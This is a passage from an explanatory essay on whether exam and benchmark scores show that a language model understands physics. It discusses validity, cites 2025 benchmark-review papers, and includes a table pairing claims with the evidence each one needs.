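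Even a deep common factor wouldn't make a model's exam score mean what a person's does. A correlation shows that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at another, but not how good they are at either. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a physics exam and 5%, 10% and 15% on a test of repairing a pump. The correlation is perfect, but none of the models can repair a pump. With people, we have a good idea of both how abilities are related and what level to expect. The common factor in models shows only how abilities are related, and only for abilities similar to those researchers have tested.

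Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because their tests covered too narrow a range, with no spatial tasks, for example. Their result is good evidence that models have some general capability, but it is a much better basis for predicting how a model will rank on another written test than for predicting that it can do a job.

### "It passed the exam, so it understands physics"

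In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose judging the validity of each claim separately. For example, high scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems are reasonable evidence that a model can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The larger the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, each of which needs its own support.

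Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The reviewers recommend first defining the ability being tested, measuring its parts separately, choosing questions that represent the whole subject and studying models' mistakes.

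"It passed the exam, so it understands physics" could mean several things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It can answer similar exam questions | Good scores on new exams that cover the whole syllabus |
| It can solve physics problems in other settings | Good scores when the format, wording and situation change |
| It can do a job that requires physics | Results on that job, or proof that exam scores predict them in models |
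| It understands physics | A definition of understanding, and several different tests that agree |

A pass on a new, well-marked exam is good evidence for the first claim. But if the exam leaves out electricity, a pass is little evidence that the machine can answer questions about circuits. Salaudeen and colleagues call this a problem of content validity.

The second claim is about external validity, or whether the result still holds in other conditions. Bean and colleagues use the AIME mathematics contest as an example. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score may not predict performance on problems with awkward numbers. A physics exam might have the same bias. People who can solve a problem can usually solve it when it is reworded, but AI systems are often sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, as Jo and Wilson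 (2025) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*.

For the third claim, researchers need to show that models with higher physics scores do the job better, and what score is high enough. They can't rely on studies of physics graduates for this, as the medical experiment showed. But they don't have to settle what understanding is. If exam scores reliably predicted how well models designed heat pumps, an engineer could use the scores for that purpose without a theory of why they worked.

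The last claim is the hardest to support because nobody can measure understanding directly. An examiner could begin with a single idea, such as Newton's first law, that an object keeps a constant velocity unless a net force acts on it. After the model states the law, the examiner could ask whether the forces balance on a lift rising at a steady speed. They do, though many people would expect a larger upward force. The model could then invent another moving object with no net force on it, and change the example so that a net force acts. The question about a chain hanging in an airliner, which Davis thought the best in his practice paper, tests the same idea in a different setting.

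Physics students who had passed the same exam would also have to answer these questions, to provide the comparison missing from the potemkin experiment. If models and students who could state the law were about equally good at using it, a pass would mean much the same for both, at least for this law. If the models were much worse, a pass would be weaker evidence of understanding for them than for students. The researchers would also need some questions that require only a remembered formula. If the models' scores on the two kinds of question always rose and fell together, the questions about using the law might measure only recall.

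Passing an exam is not enough to show that a model understands physics. There would be a good case for that claim if the model also did as well as the students on such tests across the main areas of physics. Searle would still deny that it understood anything, but no test could answer his objection.

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on how people will use it. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend asking for more evidence when a mistake could cause more harm. A pupil who wants help with practice questions may need only the first claim in the table. An engineer who wants a model to check the design of a crane needs the third, and should ask for results on cranes.
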